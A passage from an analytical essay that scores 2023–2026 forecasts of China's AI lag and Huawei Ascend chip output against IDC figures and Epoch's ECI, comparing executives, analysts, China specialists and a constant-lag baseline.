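In mid-September 2026 Xu told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure, but that, based on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend "should already have surpassed" it (in translation). News reports often left out his caveat that the share was hard to measure. One from early October gave Huawei 50% of the market and Nvidia 8%, citing unnamed analysts and figures from Huawei's conference. In June, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) had already described Huawei as overtaking Nvidia.

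IDC's count contradicts this for the first half of the year. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. The claim that Nvidia had only 8% is very hard to reconcile with these figures unless Nvidia's sales collapsed within weeks or Huawei left out most of them.

But Xu may have been right by the time he spoke. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia's shipments in China fell from about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.0 million in the second half and 680,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to about 500,000 and then 572,000. If both trends continued, Huawei passed Nvidia in the second half of 2026. Xu also had a point about measurement, because official sales are a poor guide to how many Nvidia chips reach China. Nvidia can't legally sell its Blackwell chips there, and its executives said that Chinese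 sales of the older H200 brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

Shipments also depend on what the US government allows Nvidia to sell, so Huawei could win the market without making a better chip. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had instead forecast that Nvidia and AMD would have "effectively 0 competition in China" once the stockpiled HBM ran out. Epoch expects the stockpile to last until some time in 2026, so there is still a little time for this forecast to come true, but the market has so far moved the other way. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026.

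### Did sceptics do better on chips than on models?

Sceptics predicted the quality of Chinese chips much more accurately than the quality of Chinese models. The claim that China was "years, not months" behind was wrong about models but is fair for chips, since Huawei's best chip is about four years behind Nvidia on arithmetic speed. Forecasters who expected Chinese companies to keep preferring Nvidia chips for training were also right.

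Forecasts of how many Ascend chips Huawei would make were poor, and the errors were all underestimates. For 2024, the Financial Times put production of the 910B at 200,000, while 36Kr, Bernstein and SemiAnalysis put it at 400,000 to 450,000. Kessler's forecast of 200,000 for 2025 was a quarter of the likely total. SemiAnalysis got 2025 right but was probably too low for 2026. These forecasters knew what Huawei lacked, but underestimated how much of it the company could stockpile before a rule took effect, smuggle in afterwards, or design its chips to do without.

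Most of these numbers came from semiconductor analysts, investment firms and officials. China specialists more often discussed what chips would mean for Chinese AI as a whole, so few of their statements can be compared with Ascend output. Triolo and Schaefer correctly forecast that China would have enough chips, but they were referring mainly to stockpiled Nvidia chips. Xu's admission about capacity supports Chan's testimony to Congress that China was short of computing power, but Chan gave no figure for Huawei.

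Heim and Huang's warning that the controls would have their effect later looks stronger for chips than it did for models. Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, the TSMC dies and Korean memory that supported it in 2025 are running out, and Chinese HBM can't yet replace the Korean memory. Huawei has clearly made fewer and weaker chips than it would have without the controls.

It is harder to say how much the export controls changed Chinese AI. In December, Allen (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about developments he considered "possible, perhaps even likely" if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced AI chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so his argument, even if it is a good one, can't be scored as a forecast.

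Optimists also have a mixed record. Huawei met its target date for the 950PR, but its claim to outsell Nvidia was at least premature, according to IDC's figures.

### Verdicts on chips

| Claim | Date | Type | Verdict by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend capacity will be "at or below 200,000" in 2025 (Kessler) | June 2025 | Ceiling | Wrong: about 800,000 |
| Huawei will make 805,000 Ascends in 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | Level | Right, late in the year |
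| Huawei can't make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | Ceiling | Probably wrong: 572,000 shipped in China by June |
| Chinese HBM will be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | Ceiling | About right, on an estimate that shares its data |
| The 950PR will launch in early 2026 (Huawei) | September 2025 | Trend | Right |
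| The 950DT will launch in late 2026 (Huawei) | September 2025 | Trend | Open |
| Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 2026 | Level | Open, but needs a much stronger second half |
| Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 (Epoch AI) | 2026 | Trend | Open |
| Ascends are better suited to running models than training them (many analysts) | 2025 | Level | Right through 2026 |
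| Ascend "should already have surpassed" Nvidia in China (Xu) | September 2026 | Level | Wrong for the first half of 2026, open since |
| Chinese companies will ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027 (Morgan Stanley) | October 2026 | Trend | Open |

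## Numerical forecasts and how other groups did

The China specialists' errors are evidence about China specialists in particular only if other people did better on the same question at about the same time. For example, a forecast that missed by ten months would be relatively good if everybody else missed by 15.

The obvious groups to compare with China specialists are industry leaders, who know the models from the inside but have a commercial interest, and analysts who follow AI rather than China. The specialists' forecasts can also be compared with the assumption that China's lag will equal its average over the past year, which requires no expertise.

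### What industry leaders said

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in a podcast on 3 April 2024 that China was "probably two years behind" the United States in AI. Digital Commerce 360 (2024) called this a "slight lead" for the United States, but two years was nearly twice the ECI lag at the time. Tsai blamed American chip controls for part of the gap. He also expected China to make its own advanced chips in the long run, according to Le in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. As a chairman who wants the controls lifted, he had a reason to stress the harm they do, but he also had a reason not to disparage his own company's models. His host, Norges Bank Investment Management, had an interest too. Its *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) values the fund's Alibaba shares at $3.5 billion.

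Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an investor in AI companies, was further off. In an interview on his website, from May 2024 or earlier, he said he had just visited China for the first time in three years and judged it two to three years behind the United States. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reported the same estimate and his warning that premature regulation could hurt American competitiveness. He told Bloomberg that such a lead was "an eternity" in his world, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

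Schmidt later told a Harvard audience, on 18 November 2024, that the United States was falling behind China (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In another Bloomberg interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admitted that his estimate of two to two and a half years had been wrong. He said new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had come out within a couple of weeks and rivaled the best American ones, which he "never thought would be possible". But China's best model on the ECI in November 2024, Qwen2.5, still trailed by about six months, so Schmidt had gone from greatly overestimating the lag to underestimating it.

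Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, did far better. He gave three estimates of the lag, each lower than the last. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC New York, he put the top Chinese models six to nine months behind. He put the lag at five months on 16 October 2024, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), while launching his company's Yi-Lightning model. Yi-Lightning had overtaken the first version of GPT-4o on Arena. OpenAI had released that version five months earlier, on 13 May, so Lee's figure was probably the age of that version. This is a sound way to measure a lag, and the ECI gives almost the same figure for that date.

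In March 2025 Lee said China was three months behind the US, though only in some core technologies, and claimed that it was ahead in infrastructure software engineering (Reuters' *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months with DeepSeek* (2025)). The lag on the ECI was 3.2 months. Lee had an obvious commercial reason to make the gap look small but was the most accurate of the executives, so a speaker's interest is a reason to check an estimate but doesn't show which way it is wrong.

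Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is harder to classify, because the "one or two years" he mentioned in July 2024 was the common view, which he thought missed the point.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast in January 2026 that Chinese models were "maybe" only "a matter of months behind", closer than people had expected one or two years before (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He gave no number. He was right, but the ECI lag at the time was about nine months, its longest since early 2024. Anyone who took him to mean two or three months would have underestimated the lag by about six or seven months.

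### What AI-focused forecasters said

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Many people in AI policy read it as the main argument for a race. He did not think China was close at the time, but he argued that it could still become a serious competitor. It could build power stations, chip factories and data centres faster than the United States, and it could steal American companies' algorithms and model weights. He considered theft, made possible by poor security, the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

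The essay looks ahead to the end of the decade, so most of it can't be judged yet. By late 2026, Chinese companies had come within months of the frontier without completing either route. Huawei was expected to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, so China had not outbuilt its rivals in chips. As for secrets, DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models while OpenAI kept its own private. Aschenbrenner's defenders can cite distillation, which also takes value from American models without permission, but it uses the answers a company sells to its customers, so locking up the weights would not stop it.

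*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is easier to score because it gives numbers. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company is about six months behind the American leader. Both were good forecasts. In January 2026, Guo and Xu put China's share at 15%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about six months behind, and in July scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five and a half months behind. *AI 2027* forecast the gap more than a year ahead, whereas most of the other numbers in this section are estimates of the gap at the time they were made.

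The scenario relied on a separate compute forecast, which counted China's own chips, smuggled chips and legal purchases, and still put China well behind in 2027. Some readers objected that it overlooked Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. One author replied that CloudMatrix was only about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that American companies were spending four to five times as much as Chinese ones. Together, these figures imply an eight- to tenfold compute gap if China relied on Huawei alone. Later evidence supports the reply and suggests it may even have overstated Huawei's cost-efficiency. Epoch AI has since estimated that the Ascend 950DT gives less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

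The same author thought that China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then China might have mastered extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips, while American data centres might be running short of electricity.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Julian Hazell, an AI policy researcher, is one of the few people to have attached percentages to claims about China's position. His assessment predates 2024, so it belongs with the baseline. He gave a 70% probability that the United States was much more likely than China to be the first to create transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. That question is still open. As a reader pointed out at the time, "much more likely" is already a statement of probability, so the 70% is a probability of a probability, and it isn't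 clear what event would settle it.

Hazell also gave 65% to a passage that contained three claims: that a China in second place could still matter, that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow as the technology matured. Another reader's question led him to split the figure into 90%, 90% and 80%. The numbers fit together, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.648. The split also makes the last claim scorable. The gap has shrunk, so if the question closed today his Brier score would be

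(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

This is much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. But he set no deadline, and the gap could still grow.

One reader urged Hazell to open a market on Manifold for every statement. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. Anyone opening a market has to write down a deadline and a way to settle the question, but the usual question about AI models doesn't measure how far Chinese models lag. Polymarket, a real-money betting site, has run monthly markets on which company will have the best model, settled by Arena ranking. Suppose a bettor gives Chinese companies a 5% chance of coming first in a month when none does. The bettor's Brier score is 0.0025, which is nearly perfect, whether the best Chinese model was one month behind or 14.

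Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword made a bolder forecast, giving a date but no probability. Dborin's *Prediction* measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index and extended the trend until the lag reached zero, on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same index that day.

### The constant-lag rule

Dborin's simple rule failed because it assumed that the lag would keep shrinking. The alternative is to assume no trend, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, holds a version of this view. In *What comes next with open models*, he writes that open models have always been six to 18 months behind the best closed ones, which he finds remarkably stable given how much smaller the open developers' budgets are. Even the low end of his range is twice the three-month average that Epoch AI found for open models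 up to October 2025.

For a fair test, the rule has to be fixed in advance and then applied in the same way to each date. Here it is:

predicted lag = average of the daily ECI lags over the previous 12 months

Here, the ECI lag on a given day is the age of the oldest American model that was ahead of the best Chinese model by more than one point, the margin Epoch AI uses.

At the time of Tsai's interview, GPT-4 was 386 days old, and no Chinese model with an ECI score had come near it. A year earlier, GPT-4 had been about 21 days old. The lag grew by one day per day over that year, so it averaged (21 + 386) ÷ 2, or about 204 days. The rule would therefore have given 6.7 months when the true lag was 12.7. Whenever a lag has grown at that rate for a whole year, the rule gives a figure half a year too low.

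### Errors in months

The table contains the claims since 2024 that give a number for the gap and have a date, or at least a latest possible date. The error is the difference between the estimate and the ECI lag, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. Claims such as Chan's "several months or more" have no midpoint. Lim reports Allen as saying that a lead of more than "a year or two" was unrealistic, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce cited Ryan Fedasiuk's report "China has caught up in frontier AI" in an article whose headline put the gap after Kimi K3 at a "couple of weeks". The table leaves out this figure, which is roughly four and a half months below the ECI estimate for K3, because the wording may be the headline writer's rather than Fedasiuk's.

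| Who | Date | Estimate (months) | ECI lag | Error | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Industry leaders* | | | | | |
| Tsai | April 2024 | 24 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Schmidt | By May 2024 | 24 to 36 | 13.8 at most | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| Liang, repeating the common view | July 2024 | 12 to 24 | 4.6 | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| Lee | October 2024 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Lee, for some technologies | March 2025 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
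| *Analysts* | | | | | |
| *AI 2027*, forecast for mid-2026 | April 2025 | 6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3 to 6 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| CITIC CLSA | September 2025 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| *China specialists* | | | | | |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | 2 to 3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The brokerage CITIC CLSA put the gap between Chinese and US AI at about three months and credited rapid iteration, open-source models and stockpiled chips, according to KrASIA's *China narrows AI gap with US* (2025). CITIC CLSA earns money when clients trade shares, including those of Chinese technology companies.

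The industry leaders' forecasts were off by an average of 8.3 months, compared with 4.0 for the rule on the same dates. The analysts' forecasts were off by an average of 1.0 month, compared with 0.6 for the rule. Alvin Graylin, the only China specialist in the table, was off by 2.5 months, compared with 0.7 for the rule. On these figures, the rule was more accurate than every group, although Lee and Recorded Future were more accurate than the rule.

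That result depends on treating scores within one point of each other as equal. In the summer of 2024 the best Chinese model on the ECI, DeepSeek-V2, scored 125.54, and GPT-4 scored 125.76. With the one-point margin they are equal, and the lag in July 2024 was 4.6 months. Without it, GPT-4 was still ahead and the lag was 16 months, which would make the common view that Liang repeated almost right. The leaders' average error then falls to 6.0 months, and the rule's rises to 6.3 because the longer lags of 2024 stay in its average for a year. The rule's error is also larger than the analysts', at 2.7 months compared with 1.0.

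Using the margin is better, because without it the lag would have passed 18 months by September 2024, and Epoch's published maximum is 14 months. But the comparison is weak evidence, because so small a difference can reverse its result.

This sensitivity arises because the American record hardly moved for almost a year. Among the models with ECI scores, the next to beat GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, by less than a point, so a tiny difference in score could correspond to 11 months. Progress has been much faster since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, so one point now corresponds to less than a month. The errors measured for 2025 and 2026 are therefore more reliable than those for 2024.

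The rule also has an advantage over the forecasters because it uses scores that Epoch calculated later, with many tests that did not exist in 2024. Nobody could have applied it to the ECI when Tsai or Schmidt spoke. Applying it to the benchmarks available then would have given a different answer, perhaps a worse one.

### Too few cases to rank anyone

Nine estimates are too few to show which group forecasts best, and they aren't all independent. Lee supplied two of them, and Tsai, Schmidt and Liang were all stating or repeating the view, widespread in 2024, that China was about two years behind. The industry leaders' average error is 13.6 months without Lee and 0.2 months for Lee alone, so the group's average mostly reflects which executives a journalist happened to interview.

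The groups also made their estimates at different times. Three of the five industry estimates date from before September 2024, while every analyst's estimate comes from after R1, when there was far more public data on Chinese models and the lag was mostly shorter. From October 2024 onwards, nobody in the table missed by more than two and a half months. The analysts may have done better only because the lag was easier to estimate after R1.

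The comparison shows very little about China specialists because it includes only one case, Graylin's. His forecast would look better on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag that April was 2.2 months. Ding, Sheehan, Chan, Triolo and Schaefer made claims about the size or direction of the gap in this period but didn't give a number of months, so they can't be included in the table. The comparison therefore doesn't show that specialists did worse than the analysts or better than the executives.

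Lee had the right figure in October 2024, so specialists who thought in 2023 that China was years behind can't say that no outsider could have known better by late 2024. But the specialists' critics can't treat the mistake as peculiar to people who study China, because the chairman of one of China's largest AI developers and a former head of Google both made it in the spring of 2024, with better access to the companies than almost any academic had.

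## What the forecasters say went wrong

Few of the people who misjudged Chinese AI have said so publicly. Jeffrey Ding made the clearest admission in March 2025, when he said of China's ability to make cutting-edge breakthroughs that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong" (Gordon, *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead and wiped $1 trillion*, 2025). He saw the gap closing in autumn 2024, especially among open models that were small and cheap to train. The ECI shows the gap narrowing slightly earlier, with the lag falling from 14 months to under five between May and July 2024 and then growing a little in the autumn.

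In 2023, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Ding thought that a lag of one to two years understated how far China trailed the United States, because China might not pull ahead within three years even if American innovation stopped. He later conceded that R1 showed a Chinese company could develop important methods of its own. But he kept his theory, which R1 didn't test, that China is bad at spreading technology through its economy.

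Sheehan's June 2026 article reviews events without admitting error. He writes that the gap seemed set to widen when China's rules on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, but doesn't say who thought so. He attributes the catch-up mainly to research talent and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba, and thinks regulation matters much less than such fundamentals.

In Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, Amy Zegart says DeepSeek surprised investors and the CIA, but not Stanford's AI researchers, who had followed it "for a couple of years". That can't be quite right, since DeepSeek was only about 18 months old when it released R1. It is also much easier to say afterwards that one wasn't surprised than to make a forecast. Her interviewer, the China specialist Elizabeth Economy, says she was surprised, as were some other "China folk" at a meeting with AI companies. DeepSeek's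 papers were public, and computer scientists were better placed than most China specialists to see what was new in them.

Helen Toner doesn't appear to have published a review of the "years, not months" forecast. Nine days after R1's release, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip* that Toner thought lifting the chip controls would be a "huge victory" for China. In her ChinaTalk interview later that year, Toner looked back at a different prediction, that China's economic and demographic problems would cool its rivalry with the United States.

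Kyle Chan doesn't seem to have reviewed his forecasts either, though fewer of his needed correcting. He does discuss "hedges" in AI Proem's *What the US misreads about China*, scenarios in which today's accounts of both countries turn out to be wrong.

Jordan Schneider estimated in summer 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, that China's lag had gone from 18 months to nine, back up to 12 and then down to about six. His figures rise and fall with the ECI but are mostly higher. He admitted no error and argued that each country's computing power for running AI matters more than the lag. China is still behind on that measure by 10 or 12 to one.

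Other writers say that events proved them right. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says in his *2025 letter* that China is behind in AI "but not by years", and that his 2019 hypothesis about China has moved closer to the consensus. That hypothesis was about manufacturing, so it wasn't a forecast about AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, the host of the Sinica Podcast calls China's rapid progress "all but inevitable" after years of state planning and investment in technical education. But China already had those advantages in early 2023, when its chatbots were doing badly, so they don't explain why the gap closed in 2024.

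### The dispute on LessWrong

In 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong accused its members of underestimating China and never admitting it. The post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, included a list of failed predictions. Most of the people it named were writers on AI safety rather than China specialists.

Connor Leahy, who campaigns about the dangers of AI, said on a podcast in about 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. In a 2023 post, *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*, a user called Eva_B claimed that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete for AGI by scaling up language models. In *China-AI forecasts* (2024), NathanBarnard thought it "very unlikely" that China could seriously challenge American companies in the race for transformative AI without political reform. The list also included Garrison Lovely's article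 about the congressional commission.

Lovely replied that he had only said the commission offered no evidence that China was racing towards AGI. That defence holds, because Obsolete had included this caveat from the start. He added that V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier of AI capability. This is also true, since R1 scored below o1 on the ECI, but it would not vindicate anyone who had said China was years behind. He conceded that Gwern's claim had not held up as well. Gwern had said that China had no interest in an AI arms race and would catch up a few years later.

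Leahy's defence is weaker. He compared himself to someone who was blamed in 2008 for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. But he had said there was no appreciable *risk*, which is a statement about the future, and someone who said in 2006 that there was no risk of a recession would have been wrong.

Another reader asked whether anyone had ever doubted that China could be a fast follower. Eva_B had come close in a post predicting that Chinese models would either stay weak or become powerful, cause a political scandal and be shut down by the government.

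The accuser asked Lovely what evidence would change his mind. Lovely suggested a dramatic step such as consolidating large amounts of computing power in government-owned or government-contracted projects. He cited *AI 2027*, in which almost half of China's AI computing power goes to one group of companies and over 80% of new chips go to one site. The accuser rejected this test and said China had "obviously caught up", whatever one called its behaviour.

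Lovely's test suits a claim about intent, and by Transformer's account China has not met it. The test is demanding, because a government could push hard for AGI through subsidies alone and still fail it, but Lovely applied it to both countries and said that the United States wasn't racing either. The accuser's test measures capability, so it can't show what China's leaders want. China hadn't met that test either. No Chinese model led the ECI in 2025, although the accuser wrote that China was "now in the lead".

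The accuser was right that some people on the list had been confident and wrong, but views on the forum varied. In mid-2024 Burns, in *Andrew Burns's Shortform*, called the idea that nobody needed to worry about Chinese labs "absolute nonsense" and said they were "at peer level" with Western ones. That was an exaggeration, but the lag was about five months, so it was closer to the truth than "years". Burns's evidence included a Chinese model's place in the top ten on Arena's public rankings.

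### Too much weight on chip counts

The most common explanation is that forecasters concluded from China's shortage of chips that its models would be weak. Eva_B, for example, wrote that Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800, but that the chip's slow connections would prevent them from training models much larger than those of 2023, a "hard limit" on Chinese innovation. The prediction about size held up fairly well at first. By Epoch AI's estimates, even the largest Chinese training runs of 2025 used less computation than GPT-4. The mistake was to assume that models trained with so little computation would have to be weak.

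The size of the mistake can be estimated. Suppose a follower has R times less computing power than the leader, and the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of f each year. The follower will then match the leader's model after

ln(R) / ln(f) years

For a tenfold disadvantage, the lag is 2.1 years if f is 3, which is roughly the rate that researchers had measured for 2012 to 2023. MIRI's later estimate for catching up with existing models was much higher, between 16 and 60 times a year. At those rates the lag is only seven to ten months. Forecasters could therefore have had the right number of chips and still overestimated the lag by more than a year. (The calculation doesn't prove that this was the cause, since MIRI's estimate probably relies partly on the same Chinese models whose progress it would explain.)

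People were still making this mistake after R1. In November 2025 Astral Codex Ten argued that a tenfold American advantage in computing power was worth a lead of one to two years, but the lag on the ECI was then about seven months. By Schneider's count the lag has moved between six and 18 months, which also suggests that the number of chips is a poor guide to its short-term changes. He expects the ratio of computing power to stay between ten and 13 to one for the next five years, because analysts can count the factories and machines that make the chips.

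Chips still matter. Allen told Congress that high-performance AI did need huge numbers of advanced American chips, though he saw some merit in the argument that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. Some forecasters may also have erred by counting only the chips inside China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

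### Reliance on gloomy Chinese researchers

The 2023 estimate of "at least two or three years" came directly from Chinese researchers, so this explanation clearly applies to Toner, Xiao and Ding. But not all Chinese insiders were pessimistic. Kai-Fu Lee's 2024 and 2025 estimates were almost exactly right, and the people Steve Hsu met in 2024 were confident.

Forecasters may have been misled more by outdated impressions than by pessimism. In January 2025, Andrew Ng's *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* noted that friends in both the United States and China had recently told him China was behind, although the gap had been closing for two years. "Impressions change slowly," he wrote. His own teams had been using Alibaba's Qwen models for months. The Chinese researchers of 2023 may likewise have been describing, reasonably enough, how long it had taken to match GPT-3, which was a poor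 guide to later progress.

Pessimism among Chinese insiders is sometimes justified. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported tech leaders' doubts about whether China would pull ahead. China's lag on the ECI was then about nine months, the longest in over a year, so anyone who had learned from 2023 to ignore pessimistic insiders would have been misled.

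### The expectation that censorship would slow the labs

Sheehan writes that, at first, some companies waited several months for permission to release their models, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

Many forecasters wrongly assumed that the government would demand perfect obedience. Eva_B reasoned that no developer could guarantee that a language model would never mention a forbidden subject, so the government would have to ban powerful ones. In practice, the testing rules allow some failures, since a model has to give "correct" answers to only 90% of a set of sensitive questions. The tests also come before public release, so a company can keep training better models while it waits. Regulators became more efficient as they gained experience with the technology.

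The reaction to DeepSeek was the opposite of what Eva_B had predicted. In February 2025 the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Gordon reports that telecom companies then promoted DeepSeek's models, and that technology companies, consumer companies and local officials followed. Censorship has deterred few foreign users, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

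### The belief that Chinese companies only copy

Gordon calls "The U.S. innovates, China iterates" a cliché that seemed true of AI for years. R1's training method showed that the cliché was too simple, and Ding's admission was about this point.

Chinese labs also did plenty of copying. Thomas Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute argued in 2025 that Chinese AI had a "shoddy foundation" of American technology, data and expertise. *'DeepSeek' directory*, an index on Gwern's website, lists a 2026 report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million conversations.

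It was therefore reasonable to believe that Chinese companies copied a lot. That didn't mean they would be years behind, because copying can be fast, especially when the leader sells access to its model on the day of release. The belief supports a forecast that China won't take the lead, which has been right so far, but it is little help in predicting how far behind China will be.

### Attention to famous companies

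DeepSeek was obscure. ChinaTalk wrote that even China's AI community had rarely mentioned it before December 2024, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says few people in the West had heard of it six months before it became a sensation. In the LessWrong dispute, one commenter argued that predicting DeepSeek's success would have meant saying some unknown lab would do something great at some point.

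This explains why DeepSeek's name came as a surprise, but not why people misjudged the gap. Triolo and Schaefer estimated the gap correctly without noticing DeepSeek. Months before V3 appeared, Alibaba, one of China's most famous companies, had also shown with its Qwen models that the estimate of "years" was wrong.

### Did the errors suit the people who made them?

Estimates of China's AI strength usually accompany a policy argument. Low estimates make regulation look safe. American companies can cite high ones when they ask for subsidies and lighter rules, and critics of the chip controls can cite them as evidence that the controls have failed. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* used the narrower gap between American and Chinese AI to argue for tax credits for open-source AI and for rethinking the controls.

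Eva_B was unusually open about the post's purpose, and ended it by telling companies that they should stop if fear of China was their reason for speeding up. One reader commented that the post felt like "a sophisticated sales pitch or debater's brief".

The table lists eight well-known estimates that turned out to be wrong, at least on the ECI, and shows whether each error helped the speaker's case.

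| Who | Claim | Policy or interest | Error | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | Years behind | Regulate AI | China too weak | Yes |
| Eva_B, 2023 | China can't compete for AGI | Slow down AI | China too weak | Yes |
| Tsai, April 2024 | Two years behind, partly because of chip controls | Lift the controls | China too weak | Yes |
| Schmidt, by May 2024 | Two to three years behind | Avoid early regulation | China too weak | No |
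| Delangue, December 2024 | China will start to lead in 2025 | Promote open models | China too strong | Yes |
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascend chips | Defend the controls | China too weak | Yes |
| Astral Codex Ten, November 2025 | One to two years behind | Regulate AI | China too weak | Yes |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | Two to three months behind | End the denial of chips | China too strong | Yes |

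Seven of the eight errors helped the case for a policy the forecaster favored. If each had been equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of seven or more helping would be 9 in 256, or about 3.5%. This is not strong evidence of bias, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, and it is easy to find a policy that fits an estimate after the fact. An honest mistake can also produce the same pattern, since someone who believes that China is far behind will naturally conclude that regulation is safe.

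People can also use the same estimate to support opposite policies. City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) said that most experts now put China at most six to nine months behind, and used this to criticise American companies rather than the chip controls. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially", although his administration often invokes the race to justify limiting regulation. Funding doesn't reliably indicate a publication's position either. Transformer, which criticises the race narrative, discloses that its main funder also backed CSET and RAND, two think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of containing Chinese AI.

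Motive is also a poor explanation for the biggest shared error, the estimate of a two- or three-year lag that Tsai, Schmidt, and Toner and her co-authors all accepted. Toner later defended the chip controls that Tsai wanted lifted, and Schmidt warned against the early regulation that Toner and her co-authors supported. Since their aims were so different, they probably got the estimate from a common view that few of them had checked.

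Timing can be better evidence about a single speaker. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke it. R1's success can't have been the reason for the decision, so Sacks was using it to defend a policy already in place. Ding's admission is the opposite kind of evidence, because he gave up a claim that had supported his case for regulation.
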